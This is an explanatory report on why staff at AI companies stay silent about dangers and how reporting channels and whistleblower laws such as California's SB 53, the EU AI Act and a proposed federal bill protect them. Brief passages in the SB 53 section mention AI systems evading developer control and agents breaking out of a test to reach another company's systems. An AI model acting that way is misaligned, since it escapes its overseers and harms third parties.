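*Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under* (Smith, Keil and Depledge, 2001) found in an experiment that people who thought bad news should be reported felt more responsible for reporting it, though only to someone inside the organisation. A near-exact repetition of the experiment confirmed this. But people who felt more responsible were less reluctant to tell someone in the chain of command in the original experiment, and more reluctant in the repetition. It is therefore unclear whether urging staff to take responsibility would help.

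Most of this research concerns late or failing projects rather than dangerous ones, and some of it measures what people say they would do. People may be a little more willing to speak up when a problem is dangerous. According to the MIT Sloan Management Review overview, people with a strong sense of personal morality were more willing to report bad news about a defective product that could harm others.

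### When everyone else knows too

People who are neither afraid nor resigned may still stay silent because they assume somebody else will speak up. Hussain, Shu, Tangirala and Ekkirala (2019) call this the voice bystander effect, in which people speak up less when they think others know the same thing. The Ethics Resource Center's figures fit this. About a quarter of the silent employees thought somebody else would report the problem, and about half of those who did report it said they had felt no one else would.

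A problem can be less likely to be reported when more people witness it. Suppose that one report is enough to fix a problem, and that the burden of making it is a quarter of what the fix is worth to each witness. A lone witness speaks up. If there are two, each would rather leave it to the other. Speaking and waiting are equally good options for both when each stays silent 25% of the time, which leaves a 6% chance that neither speaks. By the same reasoning, each of ten witnesses stays silent 86% of the time, and the chance that nobody speaks rises to 21%.

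People routinely stay silent about a warning posted in an open chat channel because each of the hundreds who read it can reasonably suppose that someone closer to the problem has already told the head of the team. Making one named person responsible for passing the warning on, and having them confirm in the channel that they have done so, would help more than better legal protection or a more receptive executive, since neither of those would change what each reader supposes.

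### When colleagues have to back the report

One report is often not enough to prompt action, because the recipient wants to know whether anyone else agrees. Ercole (2026) argues in *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* that this is why Britain's National Health Service keeps ignoring warnings after thirty years of inquiries and reforms. Most of the reforms were meant to protect the person who reports or to push managers to investigate, but Ercole thinks the outcome usually depends on whether colleagues back the report.

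In his mathematical model, an employee sees a violation and chooses whether to report it. Each colleague forms a slightly different impression of how serious it is, then supports the report, stands by, or builds a case against the person who made it. Managers cannot observe the severity directly, so they accept or reject the report based on how many colleagues support it.

Supporting a report takes time and causes friction. It also draws attention to the witness's own conduct, since a nurse who confirms that a ward has been unsafe for a year may have to explain what she did about it. If the managers then reject the report, those who supported it lose standing, while those who stood by may earn approval. Leaving aside the option of building a case against the reporter, Ercole shows that colleagues support a report only if the violation seems at least as severe as

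θ* = [k + φH + Δ × s/(1 − s)] / B

Here k is the direct loss from supporting the report, φH is the expected harm from scrutiny of the witness, and Δ is the advantage of not having supported the report if the managers reject it. The managers accept the report if at least a share s of the colleagues support it, and each supporter then gets credit B per unit of severity. The term s/(1 − s) appears because a colleague on the threshold between supporting the report and staying silent cannot tell whether others are more or less alarmed. To that colleague, every level of support seems equally likely, so the report seems to have a 1 − s chance of success.

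With illustrative values of B = 1, k = 1, φH = 3 and Δ = 2, if managers want half of the colleagues to support a report, colleagues do so when severity is at least 6. This threshold rises to 10 if managers want three-quarters of them to support it. The threshold falls from 6 to 3 if witnesses face no consequences for what their testimony reveals about themselves. Ercole therefore proposes an amnesty for colleagues, modelled on the leniency competition authorities offer cartel members who confess.

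The formula does not include the punishment of the original reporter. Protecting that person makes reporting more attractive but does not change the colleagues' choice, so an organisation could receive more reports without accepting a larger share of them. Fear and futility are also linked in the model, because managers punish the reporter only when they reject the report. Anything that lowers the chance of success therefore raises the chance of punishment.

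Ercole's model is theoretical, and he does not estimate its values from hospital data. He does cite cases in which colleagues acted against people who raised concerns. An independent review at University Hospitals Birmingham, for example, described a climate of fear in which colleagues as well as managers labelled such people as difficult or clinically weak.

At an AI company, colleagues would face the most scrutiny when their whole team had taken a shortcut. A researcher who confirms that the team skipped a safety test may have to explain why they did not object at the time. The researcher has less to hide if nobody broke a rule in creating the danger, but most colleagues own shares in the company, and a delayed launch could still cost them money.

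### What is different at an AI company

AI companies pay many of their staff partly in equity, which employees usually earn in instalments over several years. Employees who lose their jobs normally also lose the equity they have not yet earned, called unvested equity. For a researcher with $3 million of unvested equity, a 10% chance of dismissal means an expected loss of $300,000, not counting lost salary.

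High pay can also encourage reporting, because a researcher with several years' savings can afford to lose a job. In the Ethics Resource Center's 2011 survey, 78% of employees whose finances had become more secure over the previous two years reported the misconduct they saw, compared with 57% of those whose finances had become less secure. This is only a correlation in the general workforce, but it suggests that employees are more likely to report misconduct when they already have wealth that doesn't depend on staying in the job.

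The job market is small because only a handful of companies train frontier models. A well-known researcher may have offers from competitors within a week, but those competitors may wonder whether someone who reported one employer would report the next. The hiring managers may also know one another. A contractor who tests models for dangerous content probably has less money and fewer offers than the researcher.

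Reporting a danger is riskier and less likely to succeed when the danger breaks no law. An employee who can point to a broken law has an argument that managers find hard to dismiss and often has some legal protection. A tester who says only that a model is too dangerous to release may have neither, and can end up disputing a judgement call with the person who decides on promotions.

The tester may also be unsure that the danger exists. Suppose a model behaved strangely in a few runs, and the tester thinks there is a 30% chance that the problem is real. The company would act on half of the reports of real problems, fixing one is worth 100, and making a report harms the tester by 20 on the same scale. Reporting now has an expected benefit of 15, which is less than the harm, so the tester stays silent. If another week of testing would settle the matter, the tester can wait and report only if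 the problem is real, when the expected benefit would be 50 and the harm still 20. Waiting is therefore better for the tester than reporting now, even if the model is very likely to launch in the meantime. The company would prefer to hear at once, and it could make early reports less harmful to the tester by reducing the penalty for an honest false alarm.

### OpenAI's non-disparagement terms

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, faced a far more certain cost. When he left in 2024, the company wanted him to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a lifelong promise not to criticise it. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), he stood to lose nearly $2 million in vested equity, which he had already earned, if he refused. He refused because he wanted to be free to warn the public about the technology he had helped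 build.

A company normally retaliates after a report, if it finds out who made it and chooses to act. Under this arrangement, departing employees who wanted to keep the right to speak were threatened with a loss before they had said anything, and the loss would have been the same if they never criticized the company. Someone with only a vague worry therefore had good reason to sign. The agreement also covered former staff, who can no longer be threatened with dismissal and are often the freest to talk.

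Kokotajlo's refusal became news in May 2024, and OpenAI withdrew the terms that year after the media coverage. In October 2024 it became the first frontier developer to publish its internal whistleblowing policy, according to *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports AI staff who want to raise concerns. The order of events suggests that OpenAI acted because of the publicity, whereas the law had offered Kokotajlo little help. He had to risk nearly $2 million to bring about that publicity, and colleagues who had signed could not easily have done the same.

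In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". According to Sayidali and colleagues, the signatories objected that broad secrecy clauses kept them from speaking about the dangers they saw. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them because those laws protect people who report violations, and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Among other things, they asked for an anonymous process for current and former employees to raise concerns about risk with the company's board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.

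The letter addressed fear more directly than the belief that speaking up won't change anything. A former employee released from the agreement can speak without losing money, but an executive can still ignore the warning. An anonymous route to the board and regulators partly addresses both problems, because it hides the reporter's identity and reaches people who might act when the executive does not.

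GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, notes that private employers' practices can make employees less willing to report potentially illegal activity to federal authorities. How a company treats people who object may also deter employees from speaking up. Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Her former colleagues can hardly tell which account is right, but if they give hers any weight, they will expect a higher risk of retaliation than before.

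### What AI staff say about reporting

Few people have asked AI employees directly what keeps them quiet. AIWI interviewed current and former insiders at frontier developers and reported in 2025 that many did not know, understand or trust their company's internal reporting system. One said it felt uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures. Another expected that using official channels would lead to subtle, indirect consequences rather than dismissal.

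The second answer matters because indirect consequences are hard to prove. A researcher who loses access to computing power or an interesting project after making a report may never know why. The first answer points to a reason for silence that neither fear nor futility fully covers. Staff cannot judge the risk of using a channel they know nothing about, and they may give themselves away by asking about it.

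AIWI's interviews are thin evidence. It published its summary without giving the number of interviews, how it chose the people or which companies they worked for. It was also using the findings to campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. People who talk to a whistleblowing charity may have had worse experiences than their colleagues, or be more interested in the subject. The interviews show that some insiders distrust their company's channels, but not how many.

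A later survey may give a better idea. AIWI designed it with Coventry University for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover what concerns they could raise, what stops them and which channels they would use. To keep out impostors, it includes questions that only someone working at these companies is likely to answer correctly. AIWI promised a report, but had posted no results with the survey by June 2026. Participation is voluntary, so even a large response may leave out the most frightened employees, and some participants may not name their employer because every question is optional.

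### Do internal reporters face more retaliation?

Employees who look for advice are likely to come across the alarming figure that internal reporters make up more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases. It comes from research by the whistleblower lawyer Stephen Kohn and legal staff at his firm, according to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Vast Majority of Corporate Whistleblower Retaliation Cases Stem from Internal Disclosures* (2024). In January 2026, AIWI repeated the figure in its guidance for AI staff and added that raising a concern internally may put the person at greater risk.

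For *Empirical Data Supports Efforts to Reform Internal Corporate Whistleblower Protections*, Kohn, Petit and colleagues collected published court and agency decisions from 2010 to 2018 under two US laws that protect people who report financial wrongdoing. In 102 of these cases, the record made clear where the employee had reported. Of those employees, 91% said they had suffered retaliation for reporting only inside the company, 5% for reporting only to the government and 4% for doing both. Of the 19 employees who won on the merits, 18 had reported only internally.

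Kohn and his co-authors conclude that internal reporters face higher rates of retaliation than external reporters. But they counted only retaliation cases, and calculating a rate requires counting everyone who reported, including those who came to no harm. Most people who report do so internally, so most retaliation cases would involve internal reports even if internal and external reporting were equally risky. The Ethics Resource Center's 2011 survey, which provides a rough count of reporters, found that 18% of them went outside the company at some point and only 2% never reported internally.

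| Where the employee reported | Share of retaliation cases | Share of all reporters |
|---|---|---|
| Only inside | 91% | 82% |
| Inside and outside | 4% | 16% |
| Only outside | 5% | 2% |

If every route carried the same risk, each group's share of the cases would match its share of the reporters. People who had reported internally at some point make up 95% of the cases and 98% of the reporters, which is about as close as one could expect from such different sources. Relative to their share of the reporters, people who went only outside appear among the cases more than twice as often as those who stayed inside. But everyone who went outside at all makes up 9% of the cases and 18% of the reporters, which makes going outside look safer, so the result depends on how one groups about nine people.

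The columns also measure different things. The survey covers every kind of misconduct, while the court cases cover only financial wrongdoing. Someone who reports internally, is fired the next day and then goes to a regulator may count as an internal reporter in the court record but as both an internal and an external reporter in the survey. The court decisions also leave out everyone who settled early or never sued. Employers often cannot retaliate against an anonymous external reporter, so that route could be safer, a point Kohn and colleagues have good reason to stress.

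In global surveys in 2020 and 2023, Jaeger reports, 46% of the people who had reported misconduct said they had suffered retaliation. That figure does not separate internal from external reports, so it cannot show which route carries more risk. Other evidence points away from Kohn's conclusion. *Internal vs. external whistleblowers* (Dworkin and Baucus, 1998) examined 33 cases in which employers had wrongfully fired whistleblowers. It found that those who had reported externally faced more extensive retaliation, had stronger evidence and were more effective at changing what the organisation did. Since all 33 had lost their jobs, the study cannot show which route is more likely to end in dismissal.

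AIWI's advice to see an independent lawyer before raising a serious concern is sensible whichever route is riskier. The 90% figure is a poor reason to skip the internal report, and a tester who skips it may lose the quickest way to reach someone who can stop a release.

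## Reporting channels at AI companies and the laws behind them

Suppose a tester at OpenAI discovers, three weeks before a model is due to launch, that the team skipped some of the tests for whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The test report makes the testing look complete. The tester's manager knows about the gap but thinks it is unimportant, so the tester reports it through the company's formal internal channel.

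In January 2026, AIWI called OpenAI's whistleblowing policy the most comprehensive that any frontier developer had published. The policy has 13 pages and replaced a three-page version from October 2024. AIWI found that the new version at least partly addressed 8 of the 13 recommendations AIWI had made, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. OpenAI had seen the recommendations but said it was already revising the policy when they arrived.

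### One report from intake to appeal

At OpenAI, the compliance team coordinates incoming reports. Under the 2024 policy, the legal team had more control, which AIWI criticised because company lawyers have a duty to protect the company rather than the person reporting. The tester can report anonymously, and OpenAI promises to acknowledge a report within two business days. The 2024 policy already let the company and an anonymous reporter exchange messages. A first message rarely contains everything an investigator needs, so a report may go no further if the tester never logs in again to answer questions.

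The compliance team then triages the report, deciding what kind it is. The 2026 policy has a separate category for AI safety concerns, such as violations of the *Preparedness Framework*, unsafe model outputs and gaps in red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Skipped tests clearly belong in this category. But the tester's message also complains about a manager, so a busy compliance officer could mistake it for a quarrel between colleagues and send it to human resources. The people who understand tests for biological weapons might then never see it.

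Subject-matter experts review reports in the safety category, but the policy doesn't specify whether they work for OpenAI. Experts inside the company know the model, but some may have run the tests in question or answer to someone who did. Outside experts have less to lose but may need weeks to learn how the tests work. AIWI also found it unclear how independent the compliance team is from the legal department, human resources and the executives.

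Lawyers can affect the investigation even if they do not run it. Attorney-client privilege keeps communications between a company and its lawyers confidential, and OpenAI's policy does not rule out claiming the privilege over discussions of a report. If OpenAI dismissed the tester and the tester sued, the tester might be unable to obtain some of the best evidence of what the investigators thought.

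If the experts agree that the missing tests matter, the policy provides for a review by senior leadership and, potentially, by the board's Safety and Security Committee. The committee's involvement is optional, so someone has to decide to bring it in, and that person may be an executive who wants the launch to go ahead.

At many AI companies, an investigator would have few other people to turn to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Only Anthropic's framework described a role like that of a chief risk officer in detail. Three others, including Microsoft's, mentioned something similar without describing it. Seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors, though a company may have auditors that its framework does not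 mention.

The experts can establish that the team skipped the tests, but the chief executive or a designee decides whether to launch anyway. That person can therefore receive the tester's information in full and on time and still launch without the tests. Sometimes that is the right decision, for example if another test has already covered the same danger.

OpenAI promises the tester an update within 30 days, so it could arrive nine days after the launch. The policy also provides for a check 30 to 45 days after a case closes, but only in cases of retaliation, discrimination or harassment. Late replies worry the tester and also hurt the investigation. The tester may be the only person who would notice if the investigators have misunderstood which tests are missing, and can correct them only after hearing what they concluded.

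The policy mentions no appeal for a tester who disagrees with the outcome and no direct route to the Safety and Security Committee. A mistake at an earlier step therefore stands unless the tester writes to a director privately or goes outside the company. AIWI acknowledges that OpenAI may do more in practice than the policy commits it to, but a tester deciding whether to report can count only on those commitments.

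### What the developers disclose

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, asked developers about their reporting channels before OpenAI revised its policy and before Anthropic published one. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all replied that the people who run the channel can open investigations on their own initiative, even into senior managers, and can hire outside experts without approval. All four also said they protect people who report in good faith or with reasonable cause, without requiring them to be certain. Their other answers differed more.

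| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerns covered besides lawbreaking | Breaches of the safety framework, other credible safety concerns, pressure to keep quiet | The same, plus misleading claims about AI capabilities | The same as Anthropic | None |
| Anonymous reports | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, but no technical protection specified |
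| Protection for reports to outsiders | Broad | Broad | Broad | Only for reports to a competent regulator |
| Rules against retaliation | Set penalties | Set penalties and a procedure for investigating claims | Set penalties and a procedure for investigating claims | Neither |

The differences between the policies matter most when a danger breaks no law. xAI said its policy does not explicitly cover a tester who thinks a legal product is too dangerous to release, while the other three companies said theirs do. But outsiders mostly could not read the policies, and some of the companies' descriptions are generous. For example, when asked about reports to outside recipients such as journalists and civil-society groups, OpenAI claimed broad protection, but the passage it quoted from its policy covers only reports to government agencies that enforce laws.

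Google DeepMind said its whistleblowing policy was public because Google's code of conduct is public. The Future of Life Institute disagreed in its review and counted the company among those without a public whistleblowing policy. Google's code lists ways to raise concerns, forbids retaliation, and applies to both employees and the extended workforce. Meta's code of conduct describes reporting channels and investigations and links to an online reporting line. It also refers to a "Whistleblower and Complaint Policy" that is not public. In January 2026, AIWI still listed xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as not having published their policies.

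Anthropic had by then published a policy on non-compliance with its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which is narrower than the internal policy it described to the Future of Life Institute. People can read the published procedure before joining the company, and employees who think Anthropic has broken its framework can look it up from home without anyone knowing. For other safety concerns, employees have to rely on internal documents. Anthropic's procedure guarantees a route to a board member for reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer, which solves one problem that OpenAI's policy leaves open.

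Outsiders can hardly judge how well any of these channels work without knowing how many reports the company receives, how long it takes to handle them and how many lead to a change. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported in late 2025 that OpenAI had not committed to publishing such figures. AIWI found no such commitment in the 2026 policy either. The policy also does not mention regular reports to the board or any measure of the channel's performance.

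Some evidence suggests that practice falls short of the policies. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a New York Times report from that month that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule. Those may have been ordinary warnings to managers, in which case they are better evidence about the executives than about the formal channel. Another company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter in response to its campaign for published policies. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, would not tell Transformer which company it was, because he still hoped to work with it.

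### California's SB 53

A company can usually change its own reporting policy when it likes, and AIWI warns that such policies do not normally create legal rights. The law lets people take a company to court for punishing them over a report, but only if the report meets every legal condition on who makes it, what it covers and who receives it.

California's SB 53 is the first US state law to protect AI whistleblowers specifically. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, it applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year have additional duties.

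SB 53 gives special protection to employees in California who are responsible for assessing or managing risk. To qualify, they must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53's transparency rules. They can tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another employee in this group who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists or California's Office of Emergency Services, although developers must report their safety incidents to that office.

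*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) summarises a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come about in one of a few ways, such as through biological weapons, an autonomous cyberattack or an AI system that evades its developer's control. The employee does not have to believe a catastrophe is likely, since a material risk is enough. But it can be difficult to estimate how many people a newly discovered behaviour might harm.

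The attack on Hugging Face shows why this is difficult. An OpenAI employee who warned beforehand that the company's agents might break out of a test and reach another company's systems would have had difficulty foreseeing $1 billion in damage. The employee could have argued that agents capable of such an attack might do something far worse, but would have risked losing their job if a court rejected the argument.

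An older section of California's labour code gives other employees some protection. It covers any employee in the state who has reasonable cause to believe that the employer has violated a state or federal law and reports this to a government agency, a superior or a colleague with authority to deal with it. It applies even if such reporting is part of the employee's job, which is useful to testers. Ganz and Koch warn that elsewhere an employer may argue that a tester who found a danger was merely doing their job, not whistleblowing.

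The table below applies the two protections to some hypothetical employees in California who report to their superiors.

| What the employee reasonably believes | SB 53's protection for dangers | Older protection for reports of lawbreaking |
|---|---|---|
| A safety tester believes a model could help someone kill thousands of people with a pathogen, and no law has been broken | Yes | No |
| An engineer with no responsibility for risk believes the same | No | No |
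| A safety tester believes a model could harm 30 people at most, and no law has been broken | No | No |
| An engineer with no responsibility for risk believes the company skipped a test that its published framework promised | No | Yes |

The engineer in the last row is protected because SB 53 makes a large developer's published framework legally binding. The state can fine the developer up to $1 million for each violation. The OpenAI tester with the missing biological-weapons tests would therefore have a strong claim to protection if OpenAI had clearly committed to those tests in its framework.

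Frameworks are often vague. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including a pause in development. Commitments worded this way are almost impossible to violate, so employees would struggle to report a violation. SB 53 may encourage companies to write vaguer frameworks, which would expose them to fewer fines and leave their staff with less protection. Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification, but they do not attribute this to the law.

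SB 53 also requires large developers to run an internal channel through which their risk staff can report anonymously. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, a slightly lower standard than the reasonable cause needed to win a retaliation case. Someone with a sincere but poorly founded worry can therefore report it, but is safer doing so anonymously because they might not be protected against retaliation.

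The developer must update the reporter every month on its investigation and response. It must also tell its officers and directors about the reports and its responses every quarter. The directors therefore eventually hear about a report even if no executive chooses to tell them, but they may hear too late. If the quarterly updates come 91 days apart, the chance that one falls within the three weeks before a launch is 21/91, or about 23%.

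AIWI compared OpenAI's 2026 policy with SB 53 and found no explicit commitment to monthly updates throughout an investigation, quarterly reports to directors, annual notices to employees of their rights or a separate process for reports about senior leaders. OpenAI must obey the law regardless, but an employee who has read only the policy will not know what to expect. The policy seems more generous than the law in one respect, since it does not limit the anonymous channel to staff who work on risk.

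### Europe, New York and Illinois

The EU's rules apply to more models than California's SB 53 does. Kodama and Chen put the EU threshold at 10²⁵ computing operations for a model deployed there, a tenth of SB 53's. A company that trained its largest model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and deployed it in the EU would have duties there but none under SB 53.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code commits them to maintain channels for raising concerns, to let staff challenge decisions about risk, and to inform workers every year about the company's whistleblower protection policy. They also promise not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks, if the person has reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. Meta has not signed, so it must show in some other way that it complies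 with the EU's AI Act.

The AI Act gives employees who are dismissed for reporting a right to sue, which is more useful to them than a promise in a code. It does this through a link to the EU's Whistleblowing Directive, a 2019 law that protects people who report breaches of EU law. Kodama and Chen wrote in January 2026 that the link would take effect in August 2026 for employees whose contracts come under EU law. The requirement that a report concern a breach probably excludes fewer warnings here than it would in most American states, because a company that knows of a serious systemic risk and does nothing about it is likely to be breaching the AI Act, even if it has broken no other law.

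The European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, has had an online tool for reporting breaches of the AI Act since late 2025. For about the first nine months, the EU Whistleblower Directive did not protect people who reported such breaches. The tool is still open to more people than the directive protects. An engineer in San Francisco can use it, for example, but would have to look to Californian law for protection if their employer retaliated.

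According to Ganz and Koch, the directive requires an acknowledgement within seven days and feedback within three months. These deadlines are reasonable for a regulator that has to understand an unfamiliar system, but a company can train a model and start using it internally in less than three months. Ganz and Koch also want the authorities that receive these reports to have technical experts available. Without them, a regulator might spend most of the three months working out what a test result means.

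New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as similar to SB 53, but with a more detailed safety framework and a deadline of 72 hours, rather than 15 days, for reporting safety incidents. The shorter deadline makes internal reports more urgent, because a company can't report an incident that its staff haven't told it about.

New York's general whistleblower law may matter more to an individual employee. Ganz and Koch recommend it as a model because it protects people who disclose dangers to public health and safety, even if nobody has broken a law and the danger threatens 50 people or fewer. The tester in the table who feared harm to 30 people has no protection in California but might have some in New York. Illinois also has a frontier safety law, and Congress is considering whether federal rules should replace all three states' laws.

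### Federal law and Senator Grassley's bill

No single federal law protects all whistleblowers in the US. As Sayidali and colleagues explain, the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees, and the laws for private companies cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, which rarely include AI safety. Some of these laws cover financial wrongdoing, so an employee may be able to use them by presenting a safety problem as a financial one. For example, if OpenAI had told investors that the new model passed all its biological-weapons tests, the tester could report that the company had misled them.

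The tester's legal protection would then depend on whom they told. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that Dodd-Frank, the financial reform law passed after the 2008 crisis, protects employees from retaliation only if they have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), not just inside their company. If the tester told only OpenAI's lawyers about the misleading statement and was fired the next day, Dodd-Frank would not protect them. The ruling gives employees a reason to write to the SEC first, even when someone in the company could correct the problem sooner. SB 53 does not create this incentive, because it protects both internal and external reports.

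The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would create the first federal protection written for people who work on AI. Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa, introduced it on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The bill would cover current and former employees and contractors in any job. It would protect reports to a regulator, the attorney general, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with the authority to act.

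The bill covers security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. It also covers any "AI violation", meaning a breach of federal law or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It sets no minimum number of victims, so a danger to 30 people could qualify. Sayidali and colleagues consider the protection for reports of danger the bill's defining feature.

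However, the wording may leave a gap. Read literally, the violation is the company's failure to respond to a danger, not the danger itself. A tester who reports a danger immediately after discovering it might therefore not be protected, because the company has not yet had a chance to respond. Sayidali and colleagues read the bill as protecting people who disclose dangers, and a court might do the same. But it would be easy to add the danger itself to the definition, which would cover the first warning, often the most useful one.

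Employees who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor, and could sue the employer in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. Those who won would get their jobs back, twice their lost pay with interest, compensation, and legal costs. No contract could make employees give up these rights or go to private arbitration first.

Whether double pay is enough depends on whether it includes equity. According to self-reported data cited by Ganz and Koch, the median total pay for engineers at Anthropic is about $557,000 a year, 44% to 57% of it in equity. If a court doubled only the cash, an engineer who had been out of work for a year would receive about $480,000 to $620,000, roughly what they had lost. If it doubled the equity too, they would receive about $1.1 million. Ganz and Koch think employees can likely recover lost equity under existing case law,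 but they want the statute to say so explicitly. They also want temporary permission to stay in the country for foreign employees, who may lose their visas along with their jobs before a court hears the case.

The bill has wide support but has made little progress. Senator Chuck Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, but the Senate sent the bill to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions. Twenty-two groups sent that committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, a letter in favour of the bill, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress treats the defence bill as one it has to pass, so Sayidali and colleagues thought in August that the amendment gave the proposal its best chance of a vote.

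In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill itself by unanimous consent, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). This procedure is quick, but any senator can block a bill by objecting. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) reports that senators of both parties blocked a range of bills this way in the last week before the election campaign. The Legal 500 described Grassley's bill as still pending on 5 November.

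If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then have a majority in the Senate, and WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports that their leaders are planning comprehensive AI legislation. Bernie Sanders, who expects to lead the committee that has Grassley's bill, said Congress was far behind where it should be on AI. The bill has had sponsors from both parties from the start, so a change of majority won't necessarily hurt it.

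In the House of Representatives, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act in June 2026, a 269-page draft that includes whistleblower protections. They have since split it into separate bills. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped to recombine them for a vote in December. Trahan's office said that the package would turn the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law. That could benefit employees in other states, but employees in California could be worse off if the federal version left out the anonymous channel, the monthly updates or the quarterly reports to directors.

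### Whether to report inside first

The National Whistleblower Center, one of the groups behind the letter to Cassidy, advises insiders to generally avoid internal channels, especially those run by a company's legal department. AIWI quotes the center's reasoning that company lawyers need not pass a complaint on to the government and must act in the best interest of the company rather than the whistleblower. A dishonest executive who learns of an internal report also has time to prepare a defence or find a reason to dismiss the person who made it.

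This advice makes most sense for fraud. The executives may have committed the fraud or profited from it, in which case they already know about it and do not want to hear more. A regulator can usually still recover the money and punish those responsible a year later. But executives who do not know that an AI model is dangerous may well want to fix it, and a fine a year later does not undo the harm.

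Koch argues that good internal channels reduce misconduct, reveal risks early and keep small problems from becoming crises. He refers to evidence for this only in general terms, and his organisation helps companies improve such channels. According to figures he and Ganz cite, whistleblowers uncover 40% of fraud in other industries, while internal audits uncover 16.5%. These figures suggest that insiders know a lot, but not that they should report to their employer first.

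A stronger argument for reporting internally is that outside authorities may not be able to act in time. OpenAI promises to acknowledge a report within two business days, and the company could postpone a launch the same day. An EU authority has up to three months to give feedback. California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, but a $1 million fine is only 0.02% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $5 billion, and a company that badly wants to launch could treat it as a minor expense.

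Companies also have a selfish reason to make internal reporting work. A journalist who has worked extensively with whistleblowers writes in Transformer that nearly all of them had tried and failed to use an official channel before they approached the press or legislators. He didn't meet the people whose reports had succeeded, so his experience cannot show how often the channels work. But it suggests that many leaks begin as internal reports that a company could have dealt with quietly.

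The most useful question that AIWI suggests employees ask themselves before reporting is whether senior management is likely to be unaware of the problem. If OpenAI's chief executive has seen only the test report that looks complete, an internal report gives him new information while he can still delay the launch. If he already knows about the missing tests and has accepted the risk, the tester would do better to go to the attorney general. A tester who can't tell which is the case can report internally and to the attorney general on the same day, since SB 53 protects both reports. The protection depends on details such as the tester's job, the wording of OpenAI's framework and the size of the danger, which is another reason to see a lawyer first.

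## What a report tells the person who receives it

Suppose the tester's report about the missing biological-weapons tests reaches OpenAI's compliance team. Before anyone investigates, the team has to judge how likely the tester is to have found a serious problem, since the tester may have overlooked a second set of results. If no report had arrived, the team would have had to judge how reassuring that was.

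### One report and Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a probability given new evidence. To apply it here, suppose that 5% of planned launches have a serious safety problem, that staff report 40% of the real problems, and that somebody raises a false alarm before 5% of the launches with no such problem.

The rule is easiest to follow by counting. Of 1,000 launches, 50 have a serious problem, and staff report 20 of these. The other 950 have none, but staff raise a false alarm about 47 or 48 of them. The team therefore receives 67 or 68 reports, of which 20 are correct, so a report raises the probability of a serious problem from 5% to about 30%. As a formula:

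P(problem | report) = (0.05 × 0.40) / (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 0.30

No report arrives before the remaining 932 or 933 launches, and 30 of those have a problem. The absence of a report therefore lowers the probability of a problem from 5% to about 3%.

These results depend heavily on how willing staff are to report. The table below varies only the share of real problems that staff report.

| Share of real problems that staff report | Probability of a problem after a report | Probability of a problem after silence |
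|---|---|---|
| 80% | 46% | 1.1% |
| 40% | 30% | 3.2% |
| 10% | 10% | 4.7% |

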